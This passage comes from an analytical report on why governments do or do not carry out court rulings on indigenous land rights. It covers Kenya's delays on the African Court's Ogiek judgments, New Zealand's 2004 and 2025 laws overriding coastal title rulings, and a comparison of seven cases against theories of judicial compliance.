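At the hearing, the government admitted that it had not carried out the judgments in full. It blamed a lack of money and political reshuffles, according to The Standard's *Government cites financial constraints, political reshuffles in Ogiek case delay*. Its lawyers argued that states elsewhere had taken 8 to 11 years to comply with regional court judgments. Eight years had already passed since the 2017 judgment, and the lawyers could not say how many more Kenya needed.

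The judges ruled on 4 December 2025. The African Court's *Order (Compliance) Summary* (2025) goes through their findings.

| What Kenya had to do | What Kenya told the Court | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy the violations found in 2017 | It had applied new land and forest laws and consulted widely | Partial compliance |
| Pay KES 157.85 million | Nothing about any payment | Not done |
| Give collective title | Task forces and the National Land Commission were working on it | Not done |
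| Resolve leases on Ogiek land | It first had to check which Ogiek already had land | Not begun |
| Recognise the Ogiek fully | The 2019 census had counted them separately | Not fully done |
| Consult the Ogiek and prevent new violations | It had held meetings and kept attendance lists | Not fully done |
| Create the development fund and its committee | The legal and financial arrangements took time | No tangible progress |
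| Publish the judgments | A political transition had prevented it | Not done |
| Report within a year | It had filed a report in May 2025 | Nearly two years late |

Publishing the judgments was the easiest item on the list because it required no land, very little money and no loss to any leaseholder or neighbouring community. The judges pressed Kenya's lawyers on it repeatedly and rejected the excuse about the transition. By then, a Kenyan human rights organisation had itself published a summary in a newspaper. A government that was only short of money would probably have published the judgments first, so the failure to do so suggests that Kenya's government was unwilling to acknowledge the ruling.

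Daniel Kobei, who leads the Ogiek Peoples' Development Program, welcomed the order as a relief (The Star, *Pressure on Kenya as African Court orders immediate implementation*, 2025). He said the Ogiek had been to the African Court six times.

### The defence from domestic law

Kenya also argued that its own statutes and court decisions prevented it from carrying out the African Court's order. After the 2023 evictions, the Ogiek had asked the Environment and Land Court in Nakuru to protect them. In May 2024 that court dismissed their claims because the Mau was legally a public forest and nobody had changed its status. The government could then say that a Kenyan court had rejected the ownership that the African Court had ordered it to recognise.

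Washington's fisheries director had a similar problem in 1977, when a federal judge and the state supreme court gave him opposite instructions. The US Supreme Court, which could overrule both, eventually settled that conflict, but no court can overrule both the African Court and Kenya's courts.

The African Court answered that a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking its international obligations. The rule is long established and sensible, since otherwise a government could escape any treaty by passing a conflicting statute. The government also had some control over the legal obstacle, because Kenyan law provides ways to change a forest's status.

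The African Court's judgment is addressed to Kenya as a state, but a land registrar in Narok still takes instructions from Nairobi and from Kenyan judges. Kenya's constitution makes the treaties it has ratified part of Kenyan law, so a Kenyan judge might one day order officials to carry out the judgment. The Nakuru court did not issue such an order. Another Ogiek community, at Chepkitale in western Kenya, has since won a court ruling that restores its rights to its ancestral land, according to Obare's *Ogiek's fight for community land rights*. That ruling weakens any claim that Kenyan law rules out giving forest land back to the Ogiek, although the Chepkitale community will also need government officials to carry it out.

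### What the African Union can do

The Court's powers come from a treaty that Kenya joined in 2004. In Article 30, states promise to comply with judgments against them and to "guarantee" their execution. Article 29 makes the African Union's Executive Council, made up mainly of foreign ministers, responsible for monitoring compliance on behalf of the Assembly of heads of state. Under Article 31, the Court reports to the Assembly every year and must name the states that have not complied.

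After that, enforcement depends on the Assembly. The African Union's founding treaty lets it impose sanctions, such as cutting transport links, on members that ignore its decisions, but it has not used them to enforce the Court's judgments. Claridge writes that the Union's political bodies typically rely on diplomatic pressure, peer review and public criticism. Kenya's president is a member of the Assembly. Many of the other leaders also govern countries with contested forests and minerals, so they have little reason to set a precedent for punishing a government over indigenous land.

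In the Ogiek case the Court did not use even the limited pressure available to it. The Commission argued that the judges could report Kenya's non-compliance to the Assembly, but Claridge says they chose not to. They may have been cautious because this was their first case of this kind. They may also have worried that more governments would withdraw the declarations that let individuals sue them. Rwanda, Tanzania, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire have all done so since 2016, and the Court cannot stop others from following.

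The judges also refused to issue an interim order against further evictions. They reasoned that the alleged harm came from Kenya's failure to carry out the earlier orders, so full compliance would remedy it. This left people whose houses the guards had burned depending on the same orders that Kenya had already neglected for more than three years. Kenya might well have ignored an interim order too, but such requests may sometimes help, since the eviction planned in 2009 did not go ahead after the Commission asked for a suspension.

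Claridge regrets that the Court mostly told Kenya to obey its existing orders immediately, without adding more specific steps. The Commission had asked for a roadmap with dates and an independent body to oversee it. Academic experts advising the Court suggested naming the ministry responsible for each task. This might have helped, because an order to "the Republic of Kenya" lets every ministry wait for another to begin. Instead, the Court ordered Kenya to report within six months on every outstanding order. Claridge describes this document in one place as a detailed plan with timelines and responsible institutions, and in another as a report on progress so far, which a government could produce without deciding to do anything.

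### The Endorois

Kenya had already had a similar dispute with the Endorois, a herding people it evicted from the land around Lake Bogoria in the 1970s to create a game reserve. The African Commission decided in their favour, and the African Union endorsed the decision in early 2010. The Commission recommended that Kenya recognise the Endorois' ownership of the land, return it, compensate them and pay them royalties from the reserve.

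Kenya appointed a task force in 2014, more than four years later, with no Endorois among its members. The task force did not lead to the return of the land. The Endorois made smaller gains, including official registration of their representative organisation, but did not get title to the land.

The Commission, which issues recommendations, decided the Endorois case, while the Court, whose judgments are legally binding, decided the Ogiek case. In its 2025 order, the Court said that states' duty to comply distinguishes an international court from bodies like the Commission. That distinction has so far made little practical difference for the Ogiek. Like the Endorois, they won recognition of their land rights and then waited while a task force studied the problem. However, the Ogiek do have a detailed judicial finding that Kenya is in breach, which the Endorois never obtained.

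### Whether supervision changes anything

Claridge thinks such a finding is valuable because the Court has turned compliance from a political matter into a legal question that judges can decide. In her view, governments can no longer present a committee or a census entry as full compliance. She concedes that enforcement still depends on political will. She compares the African Court with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which supervises its judgments continuously through reports, hearings and visits. According to research she cites, this oversight raises compliance there by about 3% a year, but only if civil society groups take part.

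Events in Kenya are consistent with a small effect of that sort. The prospect of a hearing finally led the government to submit its overdue report. By November 2026, Kenya's National Treasury had also published draft Ogiek Community Development Fund Regulations and invited comments. Sayagie reports in *Treasury opens public participation on Sh157.85m Ogiek compensation fund* that the regulations would provide a framework for managing the KES 157.85 million. The government had said at the 2025 hearing that the fund needed public participation and parliamentary approval, so the Treasury has begun at least one of those steps, more than three years after the fund should have existed.

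The government can move much faster when it wants to. In August 2026 President William Ruto declared the Mau evictions issue closed after 13,000 evictees in Narok South received KES 200,000 each, according to allAfrica's *Ruto Declares Mau Evictions Chapter Closed As 13,000 Evictees Receive Sh200,000 Each* (2026). The total was KES 2.6 billion, more than 16 times what the African Court had awarded the Ogiek. Some of the recipients may have been Ogiek, but the payments were separate from the Court's award. A 2022 judgment had rejected compensation claims by Mau evictees, according to Sayagie in *Ruto's Sh2.6b Mau payout raises legal questions*, but the government still found the money for the payments while telling the African Court that it could not afford to comply.

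The payout also fits the government's policy for the forest. Ruto wants the Mau to remain protected, and an earlier group of 2,000 families had received KES 300,000 each to leave and buy land elsewhere. The African Court had ordered the government to let the Ogiek own their part of the forest. Claridge suggests that governments resist collective title because it challenges state control over forests and minerals.

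The Ogiek have seen little change on land. John Samorai, an Ogiek leader, told The Standard in June 2026 that there had been "no meaningful or positive shifts" since the rulings. In September, OPDP, Land is Life and MADRE told the United Nations in their *Joint Submission to the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women* (2026) that the Ogiek still faced forced evictions and insecure tenure. Kenya's next progress report to the African Court was due on 4 June 2026 and was still pending when Claridge's article appeared.

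## New Zealand: foreshore and seabed rulings cancelled by Parliament

New Zealand's governments have twice responded to court rulings on Māori rights to the coast by having Parliament change the law. In 2003 the Court of Appeal held that Māori could ask a court to recognise their customary title to the foreshore and seabed, and Parliament removed that right by statute the next year. In 2025 Parliament cancelled titles that judges had already granted. Neither government had to disobey a court, because New Zealand's judges must apply whatever Parliament enacts.

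### Why Parliament has the last word

New Zealand follows the principle of parliamentary sovereignty, under which Parliament can make or repeal any law and no court can strike its laws down. The country has no written constitution that ranks above ordinary statutes. Judges will not read a statute as taking away customary rights unless Parliament's intention is plain, but if it is, they must apply the statute. Parliament has only one chamber, where the government usually has a majority, so a cabinet that dislikes a ruling can normally change the law behind it.

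Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. It promised that Māori would keep their lands and fisheries, but it does not limit Parliament's power. Courts can generally enforce it only where a statute provides for it. The Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates breaches of the Treaty, can usually only make recommendations.

### Ngāti Apa and the 2004 Act

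Several iwi (tribes) at the top of the South Island, where marine farming was expanding, asked the Māori Land Court to declare that the foreshore and seabed of the Marlborough Sounds were Māori customary land. The government argued that the court could not hear the claim. According to *Maori customary title*, an Australian case note by the National Native Title Tribunal, the dispute reached the higher courts as eight legal questions. On 19 June 2003 the Court of Appeal ruled for the iwi in *Attorney-General v Ngāti Apa*.

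The judges held that earlier statutes had not extinguished customary title to the foreshore and seabed, and that the Māori Land Court could examine the evidence. They did not award title to anyone. Chief Justice Sian Elias, whom Hickford (2015) quotes, thought the iwi might not prove enough to obtain ordinary freehold ownership, but saw no reason to stop them from trying.

Nick Smith, an opposition MP, said the ruling would "open the floodgates" to claims over almost any stretch of coastline, Young reported in the New Zealand Herald. He urged the Labour government to appeal to the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, but the government chose to legislate. The Foreshore and Seabed Act 2004 extinguished whatever customary title Māori still had in the foreshore and seabed, made the Crown the owner and offered limited recognition in its place. The Act also prevented any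 detailed examination of the facts, as Hickford points out, so nobody found out how much of the coast the iwi could have claimed.

Thousands of people marched on Parliament in May 2004 against the plan. Tariana Turia, a Labour minister, voted against her own government and left to help found the Māori Party (now Te Pāti Māori). In *Minister Of Injustice Seeks To Entrench Largest Land Confiscation In History*, the party still calls the 2004 Act its "genesis". It won four seats in 2005, and after the 2008 election it supported a National Party government that had agreed to review the Act. Māori thus got the Act repealed through a coalition deal after losing the chance to have their claims heard in court.

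### The 2011 Act and its test

The replacement, the Marine and Coastal Area (Takutai Moana) Act 2011, ended Crown ownership and provided that nobody can own the common marine and coastal area, which runs from the high-tide line to 12 nautical miles offshore. The Act also revived the customary interests that Parliament had extinguished in 2004. An iwi, a hapū (a clan within an iwi) or a whānau (an extended family) could apply to the High Court for customary marine title or negotiate it with the government.

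This title is much weaker than ownership of land. *Amendments to the Marine and Coastal Area (Takutai Moana) Act 2011* (2025), by Te Tari Whakatau, the government office in charge, lists what a holder receives. The most valuable right is probably the power to refuse certain resource consents, the permits that a new marine farm or wharf may need. Holders also own some minerals, but not gold, silver, uranium or petroleum. They cannot keep the public from walking, fishing or sailing in the area, except where necessary to protect sacred places.

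To win title, a group had to prove that it held the area under tikanga, Māori customary law and practice. It also had to have "exclusively used and occupied" the area from 1840 to the present without substantial interruption. A group could not win title that a law had extinguished. Applications closed on 3 April 2017. The Waitangi Tribunal later criticised the Act, including this deadline and what it considered a biased test, according to RNZ's *Takutai Moana Act breaches Treaty principles*.

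### The Edwards litigation

The leading case began with an application by the late Claude Edwards on behalf of Te Whakatōhea, an iwi in the eastern Bay of Plenty. Various hapū later made their own applications. In May 2021 the High Court granted three titles in the area, and several parties appealed.

Much of the argument was about how exclusive a group's use had to be. Other people have fished and sailed along most of the coast since 1840, and Māori usually had no legal power to turn them away. In October 2023 a majority of the Court of Appeal worried that a strict test "would in many cases extinguish" the interests that the Act was supposed to recognise (quoted in Newstalk ZB's *Foreshore and seabed Supreme Court finds Court of Appeal erred in decision*). The majority therefore took a narrow view of what counted as a substantial interruption, which made title easier to obtain.

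The government appealed. On 25 July 2024, while the appeal was pending, it announced that it would also change the Act, and it introduced the bill in September. On 2 December the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the government on the meaning of the test, according to the court's summary of the judgment, *Whakatōhea Kotahitanga Waka (Edwards) and Others v Ngāti Ira o Waioweka* (2024). The judges agreed that the Court of Appeal had taken too narrow a view of interruptions, but they did not adopt a literal test. Because the sea cannot be fenced off, they looked for extensive use of an area, together with an intention and some capacity to control it.

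Ngāi Tahu is the largest iwi in the South Island. Te Rūnanga o Ngāi Tahu's *Supreme Court Decision Shows Need For Government To Stop Interfering In The* argued that the judges had made the legal test significantly harder to meet and that the bill was unnecessary. The government went ahead anyway, and Parliament passed the bill in October 2025.

### What the 2025 amendment changed

The New Zealand Parliament's *Marine and Coastal Area (Takutai Moana) (Customary Marine Title) Amendment Act 2025* (2025) replaced much of the Supreme Court's test.

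| Question | Supreme Court, 2024 | Amendment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What is exclusive use and occupation? | Extensive use, with an intention and some capacity to control the area | The intention and the ability to control the area to the exclusion of others |
| Who has to prove the point about interruption? | Opponents must prove that one occurred, once the applicants have proved use since 1840 | Applicants must prove that there was no substantial interruption |
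| Can other people's lawful fishing and boating interrupt a group's use? | They can contribute, but courts should be slow to find a substantial interruption | Yes, and courts can add up the effects of several activities |
| Do spiritual and cultural ties count? | Yes, among other factors | Only if they involve a physical activity or use |

The amendment requires judges to put its purposes ahead of the Act's section on the Treaty of Waitangi. It also lists judgments whose reasoning Parliament was overriding, including the Supreme Court's December 2024 decision in the government's favour.

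Parliament backdated the new test to 25 July 2024, the day of the government's announcement. Any title that a court had granted under the old test after that date was legally treated as never having existed, and nobody was entitled to compensation.

### What happened to the groups that had won

Seven cases needed a rehearing. The High Court had already awarded title in four of them, one each in Wairarapa, Aotea Harbour, Kāpiti-Manawatū and the Ruapuke islands. Judgments in the other three were still pending when the government published its list. The government set aside up to $15 million towards the cost of the rehearings, available from July 2026.

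Neighbouring groups had different outcomes because of the cut-off date. Groups on the Wairarapa coast south of the Whareama River won title in February 2024, in the High Court of New Zealand's *Re Ngāi Tūmapūhia-a-Rangi Hapū Inc* (2024), and kept it, subject to an appeal under the old law. Their neighbours to the north did not receive a judgment until December, and the amendment cancelled it.

The High Court heard the case of Ātiawa ki Whakarongotai, a group on the Kāpiti coast, in May and June 2024, before the government had announced any plans. The judgment came a year later and found that the group alone had the necessary relationship with most of the area it claimed. Parliament cancelled that judgment too, so the group lost its title because the judge had not issued the decision by July 2024.

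The High Court granted title to the landowning families of Ruapuke, a group of islands off the southern end of the South Island, in August 2025, and Justice Churchman granted it again under the stricter test in February 2026. The Maritime Law Association of Australia and New Zealand's *High Court Issues First Decision Under New MACA Amendments* (2026), an article by a lawyer at the firm that represented the families, explains why the case was unusually easy. Māori had owned all the islands continuously since 1840, few outsiders went there, and the Attorney-General accepted that the families would probably meet the new test. Churchman held that applicants still need not have excluded everyone else, which may help other groups. But groups beside towns, ports and popular beaches will find it much harder to show that nobody interrupted their use.

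The Edwards case continues under the old law because the High Court first decided it in 2021. In August 2025 the Supreme Court extended one of the titles to the whole of Ōhiwa Harbour and sent other questions back to the High Court. That court was dealing with the rehearing in May 2026, according to *Minute of Harvey J Whakatohea Rehearing* (Harvey, 2026). Ngāti Porou, an East Coast iwi with its own 2019 statute, also kept the old test for its future claims.

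### Restoring the law or taking rights away

The government said it was restoring what Parliament had meant in 2011. It called the Supreme Court's decision helpful but "not sufficiently exacting" and argued that Parliament, not the courts, should settle the test because the rights at stake were so significant. It also wanted the same test to apply to every case decided after its announcement. National and New Zealand First had included the change in their 2023 coalition agreement, according to RNZ's *A question of intent* (2025).

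The wording of the 2011 Act gives some support to the government's argument that the amendment restored the Act's original intention. "Exclusively used and occupied" sounds demanding, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed that the Court of Appeal had got part of the test wrong. But Chris Finlayson, the National attorney-general who developed the Act and took it through Parliament, strongly disputed the government's account of what it was meant to do. One minister cannot speak for everyone who voted for a law, but his objection weakens an argument based on its intention.

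Public access is a weaker argument for the amendment, because the 2011 Act already protected walking, fishing and navigation, and the Supreme Court's ruling left those protections in place. The amendment matters more to companies and councils that want to build or farm in the sea, because they may need a title holder's permission. They have a legitimate interest in knowing who can refuse them, but backdating the amendment left groups that had already won in court with much less certainty. Parliament normally lets people keep judgments they have won, even when it changes the law retrospectively.

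The Waitangi Tribunal held an urgent inquiry before the bill reached Parliament. In September 2024 it found that the government had dismissed official advice and failed to consult Māori, as reported in RNZ's *Waitangi Tribunal findings on customary marine title changes no surprise to iwi* (2024). The Tribunal called the plan a "gross breach of the Treaty" in its *The Takutai Moana Act 2011 Urgent Inquiry Stage 1 Report* (2024), which the government was free to disregard.

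Protesters gathered on beaches around the country when the bill passed, and opponents called it a modern raupatu (Crown confiscation of Māori land), according to Te Ao Māori News' *Final showdown in Parliament as Government pushes through Marine and Coastal Area* (2025). Ngāi Tahu objected that groups that had already proved their case would have to pay for costly rehearings.

In early 2026, Ngāti Manuhiri, an iwi north of Auckland, announced a High Court challenge to the amendment, arguing that it discriminates against Māori and denies them access to justice (Ngāti Manuhiri's *Ngati Manuhiri To Challenge Retrospective Marine And Coastal Area Law Changes In*). A judge who agreed could declare the amendment inconsistent with the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act. The declaration would embarrass the government and oblige it to respond, but the amendment would stay in force.

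Parliament can stop courts from making even a declaration. In June 2026 the Court of Appeal held that the High Court had no power to hear a request for a declaration about a Treaty settlement statute, because that statute barred such challenges, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Court of Appeal upholds Treaty settlement ouster clause barring rights challenge*. The 2025 amendment contains no such clause.

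### The 2026 election

Before the November 2026 election, Labour promised to scrap the changes (Waenga (2026), in *Cushla Tangaere-Manuel*), but it is unlikely to get the chance soon. National, Act and New Zealand First, the parties behind the amendment, won 65 of the 130 seats (MacManus (2026), in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58, and the centrist party Opportunity won seven. Even if Opportunity joined the opposition in voting for repeal, the vote would be tied 65–65, and tied votes fail in New Zealand's Parliament.

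The outgoing coalition also needs Opportunity to govern. Opportunity could in principle ask for changes to the amendment in return for its support, but New Zealand First, which secured the amendment in the last coalition talks, would also be part of the negotiations. Talks were continuing in early December, and in *Kingmaker or spoiler?* Oliver (2026) thought a new government was unlikely before the new year. Until Parliament changes the law again, the remaining rehearings will go ahead under the stricter test.

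### A right in a statute and a right in a constitution

Since 2011, Māori claims to the coast have rested on a statute, so Parliament could change them with one more vote. New Zealand's government needed only a bare majority in a single house to override the courts. In Brazil, the Supreme Federal Court was able to strike down a similar override, the time frame law, and politicians there now need a constitutional amendment to get around the ruling.

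New Zealand's Parliament ruled out compensation. In the United States, the Constitution does not stop Congress from breaking Indian treaties, but the government may have to pay for treaty land it takes.

Supporters of parliamentary sovereignty can argue that elected politicians should be able to correct judges, and that voters can then correct the politicians. The Māori Party did persuade Parliament to repeal the 2004 Act. Repeal would have been harder if a constitution had made the Crown the owner of the foreshore. But it took seven years and a new government willing to make a deal with the party. New Zealand First later used the same kind of bargaining to make the replacement Act stricter, and groups that had meanwhile won titles in court lost them.

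## What separated the rulings that were carried out from those that were not

Soldiers removed the Cherokee from their land six years after the Supreme Court upheld the tribe's right to govern it. The tribes of western Washington, by contrast, were catching about half of the salmon ten years after Judge Boldt ruled for them. The first table below shows who had to act on the ruling in each of the seven cases and who could have made them do it.

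| Case | Who had to act | Who could carry out the ruling | Did the enforcer answer to the loser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Worcester* (1832) | A Georgia court | Georgia's judges and jailers; federal troops | Georgia's jailers did. The troops answered to Jackson, who was not a party but sided with Georgia |
| Washington salmon (1974) | State fisheries and game departments; from 1977, fishermen too | State patrol officers; later the Coast Guard, federal fisheries officers and marshals | State officers did, federal officers did not |
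| *McGirt* (2020) | Oklahoma's courts and prosecutors | State judges, by throwing out convictions | No |
| Brazil (2020–21) | The federal government | Federal Police, armed forces, Ibama | Yes |
| Botswana (2006) | Nobody by name, since the court only answered questions | Police and wildlife officers | Yes |
| Kenya (2017 and 2022) | The Republic of Kenya | Land registrars, treasury officials, forest guards | Yes |
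| New Zealand (2003 and 2024–25) | Courts, by hearing claims and granting titles | The same courts | No, but Parliament could change the law |

The second table shows what obedience would have cost and what the winners received.

| Case | Cost of obeying | Visibility of disobedience | Time from ruling to result | What the winners got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Worcester* | Two prisoners; under Marshall's full reasoning, the Cherokee land and its gold | High | 10 months to a pardon | Two missionaries went free; the Cherokee lost their land |
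| Washington salmon | Half the catch; later, billions of dollars for culverts | High, because biologists counted the catch | About 10 years for the fish; culverts unfinished | 49% of the catch by 1984 |
| *McGirt* | Control of thousands of criminal cases a year | High, because every prosecution leaves a record | Months | An end to most state prosecutions of the reservations' own citizens, but not to state taxes |
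| Brazil | Large, long operations against the miners | Fairly high, through mining alerts | Under two years from the 2021 order to the first big operations | Very little mining left in the Yanomami territory by 2026 |
| Botswana | Low | Low, in a remote reserve and under a vague order | Immediate for the listed applicants; nearly five years for water | A right to live there and to pay for boreholes |
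| Kenya | About $1.2 million, and title to contested forest | High in Arusha, lower at home | No land or money after nine years | Draft rules for a compensation fund |
| New Zealand | Little money, but a veto over some coastal building | None needed: Parliament acted openly and lawfully | Cancelled by Parliament in 2004 and again in 2025 | A limited title, for the groups that kept it |

Cost alone does not explain which rulings were carried out. By December 2025 Kenya had not published the African Court's judgments, although publishing them would have cost almost nothing. Botswana would not let the San reopen a borehole at their own expense. Washington State, on the other hand, has found billions of dollars for culverts.

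Rulings were more likely to be carried out when the enforcer did not answer to the losing side. In Georgia, Botswana and Kenya, officials had to enforce rulings against their own governments, and they did little that those governments opposed. In Washington and Oklahoma, federal officers or state judges could act without the losing officials' consent, and the winners got much of what the rulings had promised. Brazil's police answered to the president throughout, but from 2023 the president wanted the miners removed from Yanomami land, so the Yanomami no longer needed an independent enforcer. New Zealand is an exception, because its judges were independent but some groups still lost their titles.

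Seven cases cannot settle the question. Washington differs from Kenya in many other ways. It is wealthier, for example, and the United States sued on the tribes' side. But the cases are useful for testing more general explanations of why governments obey courts.

### Rulings that courts can carry out themselves

*The Supreme Court is constrained by public opinion* (Hall, 2015) sorts US Supreme Court rulings by who has to implement them. It calls a ruling "vertical" if lower courts can put it into effect, as in criminal law, and "lateral" if it needs elected officials or their agents. Lower courts nearly always follow the Supreme Court, but elected officials have to think about voters.

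Hall tested this idea on 57 important decisions from 1954 to 2006. According to Paris (2013), in a review of Hall's book *The Nature of Supreme Court Power*, officials had significant room to disregard only rulings that were both lateral and unpopular, such as those against school segregation and school prayer. The 1973 abortion ruling *Roe v. Wade*, which the Court overruled in 2022, was unpopular in much of the country but vertical. A state could enforce an abortion ban only by prosecuting people, and judges would throw out the prosecutions. Hall's point, as Paris sums it up, is that the Court controls neither force nor spending but often controls who can be jailed.

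*McGirt* fits this account almost perfectly. The governor campaigned against the ruling, but Oklahoma needed judges to imprison Indians for crimes on the reservation, and those judges considered themselves bound by the ruling. The Washington ruling was lateral at first because it depended on a hostile fisheries department. In 1977 Boldt made part of it vertical by giving orders directly to the fishermen and having violators cited to appear in his own court. He still needed federal boats, but he no longer had to rely on a county prosecutor.

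*Worcester* fits Hall's distinction poorly. It was a criminal case in which a lower court only had to cancel a conviction, so by his distinction it should have been among the easiest rulings to carry out. It was not carried out because the Georgia judge refused. State judges in Washington also worked against Boldt's orders for years. Hall's distinction depends on judges obeying higher courts, which they nearly always did in the period he studied but had not always done before.

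Rulings are also more likely to be carried out when many people have a reason to go back to court, as Oklahoma's criminal defendants did. Only Worcester and Butler could complain that Georgia had disobeyed, and Georgia pardoned them. Martin Sweet's *Merely Judgment* (2010), which Paris reviewed together with Hall's book, argues that officials often escape rulings by making sure that nobody sues to enforce them. Paris thinks Sweet's evidence from three American cities fails to support this argument, but the argument describes what Georgia did well.

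Paris's main criticism of Hall is that counting changes in behaviour can miss evasion. The police, for example, found it fairly easy to work around the ruling that requires them to tell suspects their rights. The Botswana ruling would also look like a success in a simple count because the listed applicants went home, but they had no water supply and some of their relatives needed permits to join them.

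### Support from the other branches

Gerald Rosenberg is much more pessimistic than Hall. He concluded in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that US courts can "almost never" produce significant social reform. Epstein (1991), in a review of *The Hollow Hope*, lists the conditions that he thinks must all hold before they can:

- There is ample legal precedent for the change.
- Substantial numbers in Congress support it, and so does the executive.
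- Some citizens support it, or at least few oppose it.
- Somebody rewards compliance or punishes refusal, or private businesses can carry out the ruling, or the officials in charge want to act and can use the order to obtain money or deflect blame.

The condition that the executive wanted what the court ordered fits the cases best. Jackson, Bolsonaro and Kenya's presidents did not, and the peoples who had won in court waited or lost. Brazil after 2023 also met the last condition, since the government created a budget line for Ibama's work on the court case.

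The condition about Congress fits the cases less well. The Washington tribes had little visible help from Congress, and one of the state's senators was questioning what the government spent on their case. They needed Congress only to leave their treaties alone, and it did. New Zealand's Parliament, where a government can usually pass what it likes, took a more active part. The condition about citizens hardly separates the cases, because even the Cherokee had many white supporters.

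In *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes*, a reply to his critics, Rosenberg says his claim covers only reforms that affect large groups across the country, not a lawsuit to change how a single agency works. Most of the seven cases concern one fishery, forest or reserve, so the tribes' success in Washington does not refute him.

In the same reply, Rosenberg rejects the idea that the Supreme Court could have ended school segregation sooner by using stronger language in the 1950s. The Brazilian case partly supports his view. Justice Barroso's second order was far stronger than his first, yet the mining kept spreading until the government changed. Boldt's 1977 injunction was stronger too, but it also changed who would enforce it, which was probably more important. The wording may have mattered more in Botswana, because an order to readmit the whole community would at least have removed the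 government's main excuse.

In *Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts*, a review of the book's third edition, Dixon (2024) also worries that the Supreme Court may itself reverse progressive change. Something like this happened to the Muscogee in 2022, when the Court gave Oklahoma back part of the power that *McGirt* had taken away.

### Whether voters notice, and whether they mind

Politicians might also obey courts because they fear voters. Vanberg (2004), in *Transparency and Judicial Deference*, argues from a study of Germany's constitutional court that this fear depends on how much the public supports the court and how likely it is that enough people would notice an evasion.

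Vanberg's *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* gives examples of governments evading even respected courts. In 1995 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a Bavarian rule that required a crucifix in every elementary school classroom. More than 700,000 people signed a petition against the ruling, and Bavaria passed a new law that again put a cross in every classroom, though a principal had to look for a compromise if parents objected. The US Congress also kept using a type of veto over government agencies after the Supreme Court struck it down in 1983, putting it into more than 200 new statutes within ten years.

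Botswana fits the part of his argument about visibility. Few voters would have known which San families had permits, and the government could say it was following the ruling. In Brazil, photographs of starving Yanomami children made the government's neglect much harder to ignore.

Publicity did not help the Cherokee, because Georgia's voters wanted Cherokee land. Newspapers also covered the illegal fishing in Washington and the marches against New Zealand's 2004 Act. Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend (2021) quote an earlier definition of Vanberg's, in which evasion in a "transparent environment" both becomes public and causes a backlash, and they find it imprecise. For a small indigenous people, publicity often doesn't lead to a backlash, since most voters may know what the government is doing and approve of it.

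Elections can work against compliance. In *Past Regret, Future Fear*, Parente (2019) studied Latin American governments that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had ruled against. In cases that implicated the military, governments became less likely to comply as an election approached if the public trusted the military, and more likely if the public distrusted it.

Disobedience can also be visible to a judge without attracting much public attention. Boldt could act because he knew from the biologists' counts how few fish the tribes had caught. Pérez-Liñán and García Atehortúa (2024), in *Oversight Hearings, Stakeholder Engagement, and Compliance in the Inter-American Court*, found a similar effect in hearings where judges question officials about their progress in carrying out orders. In a matched comparison, states complied with about 5% of orders a year when the Court held a hearing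 and about 2% when it did not. Most of these hearings were private. They helped only in countries with a strong civil society, so people outside the government still had to monitor compliance.

Barry Weingast's article *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) explains why the majority so often stays out of these disputes. Weingast imagines a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. If he robs one group, he falls if both resist, but victims who resist alone fail and suffer for trying. The other group is therefore tempted to stay out, especially if the ruler shares what he has taken. To deter him, both groups have to agree in advance which acts they will resist together, whoever the victim is. A constitution can provide that agreement, and a court can use a ruling to tell everyone that the ruler has broken it.

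Georgia distributed Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery, much like the ruler in Weingast's model who keeps one group's support by sharing what he takes from another. For a few weeks in the winter of 1832–33, South Carolina's defiance gave other Americans a reason to care whether a state obeyed the Supreme Court, but Georgia pardoned the imprisoned missionaries before anyone had to enforce the ruling. Māori did better after 2004 because they had enough votes to bargain with a party that needed a coalition partner.

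The Washington tribes are the exception. Most of their neighbours never supported them, and in 1984 the state's voters approved an initiative against them. But the tribes did not need majority support in the state, because the federal government could enforce the ruling and the non-Indian fishermen were a small minority of the national electorate.

### Obedience as a habit

Justice Stephen Breyer thinks that people have to learn to obey courts. In *Making Our Democracy Work* (2010), as Turtle Talk quotes him, he calls following the law "a matter of custom, if habit, of widely shared understandings". In his view, people comply with decisions they strongly dislike because they expect everyone else to do the same. He treats *Worcester* as a warning of what can happen before that habit has formed.

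This explains why judges obey other judges, which Hall takes for granted. In 2020 Oklahoma's judges released people their own state had convicted, apparently without anyone threatening to send marshals. It also fits the end of the Washington dispute, when the state largely complied after the Supreme Court ruled.

Washington's officials had resisted lower federal courts for five years before that, however, so their habit of obedience applied mainly to the Supreme Court. Kenya's government cites the Nakuru court's ruling against the Ogiek but neglects the African Court's judgments. Officials in Botswana usually followed the exact words of the rulings, but this did the San limited good. No habit could have formed quickly enough to explain what happened in Brazil within weeks of a change of president.

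Turtle Talk argues that Breyer's account leaves out violence. Georgia won because it was willing to kill people and take their property by force, and because Congress and the president let it. The blog also wrote in 2010 that nobody serious would simply refuse to comply with a Supreme Court mandate anymore. That may still be true of the Supreme Court, but federal district judges have repeatedly found that the second Trump administration violated their orders. Turtle Talk also argues that Indian nations have no way to resist when the Court rules against them, because they depend on everyone else's obedience.

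### How often governments obey human rights courts

Nobody seems to have counted how often governments obey their own courts' rulings for indigenous peoples. Researchers have better figures for international human rights courts, especially the Inter-American Court, which keeps its own record of compliance. *From terra nullius to Indigenous collective land rights* (Vivas-Barrera, Quintero-Sánchez and Pérez-Salazar, 2023) covers that court's judgments on the collective land of indigenous and tribal peoples. For the African Court, there is little beyond a figure in one of its own reports. Lawyers consider that figure unreliable, according to the environmental news site Mongabay. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights publishes its own count of compliance with its recommendations.

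| Body | What was counted | Fully carried out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-American Court | 218 judgments, to 2017 | 13% | Parente |
| Inter-American Court | 1,055 separate orders, to 2015 | 47% | Parente |
| Inter-American Court | 1,878 separate orders, to 2019 | 40% | Pérez-Liñán and García Atehortúa |
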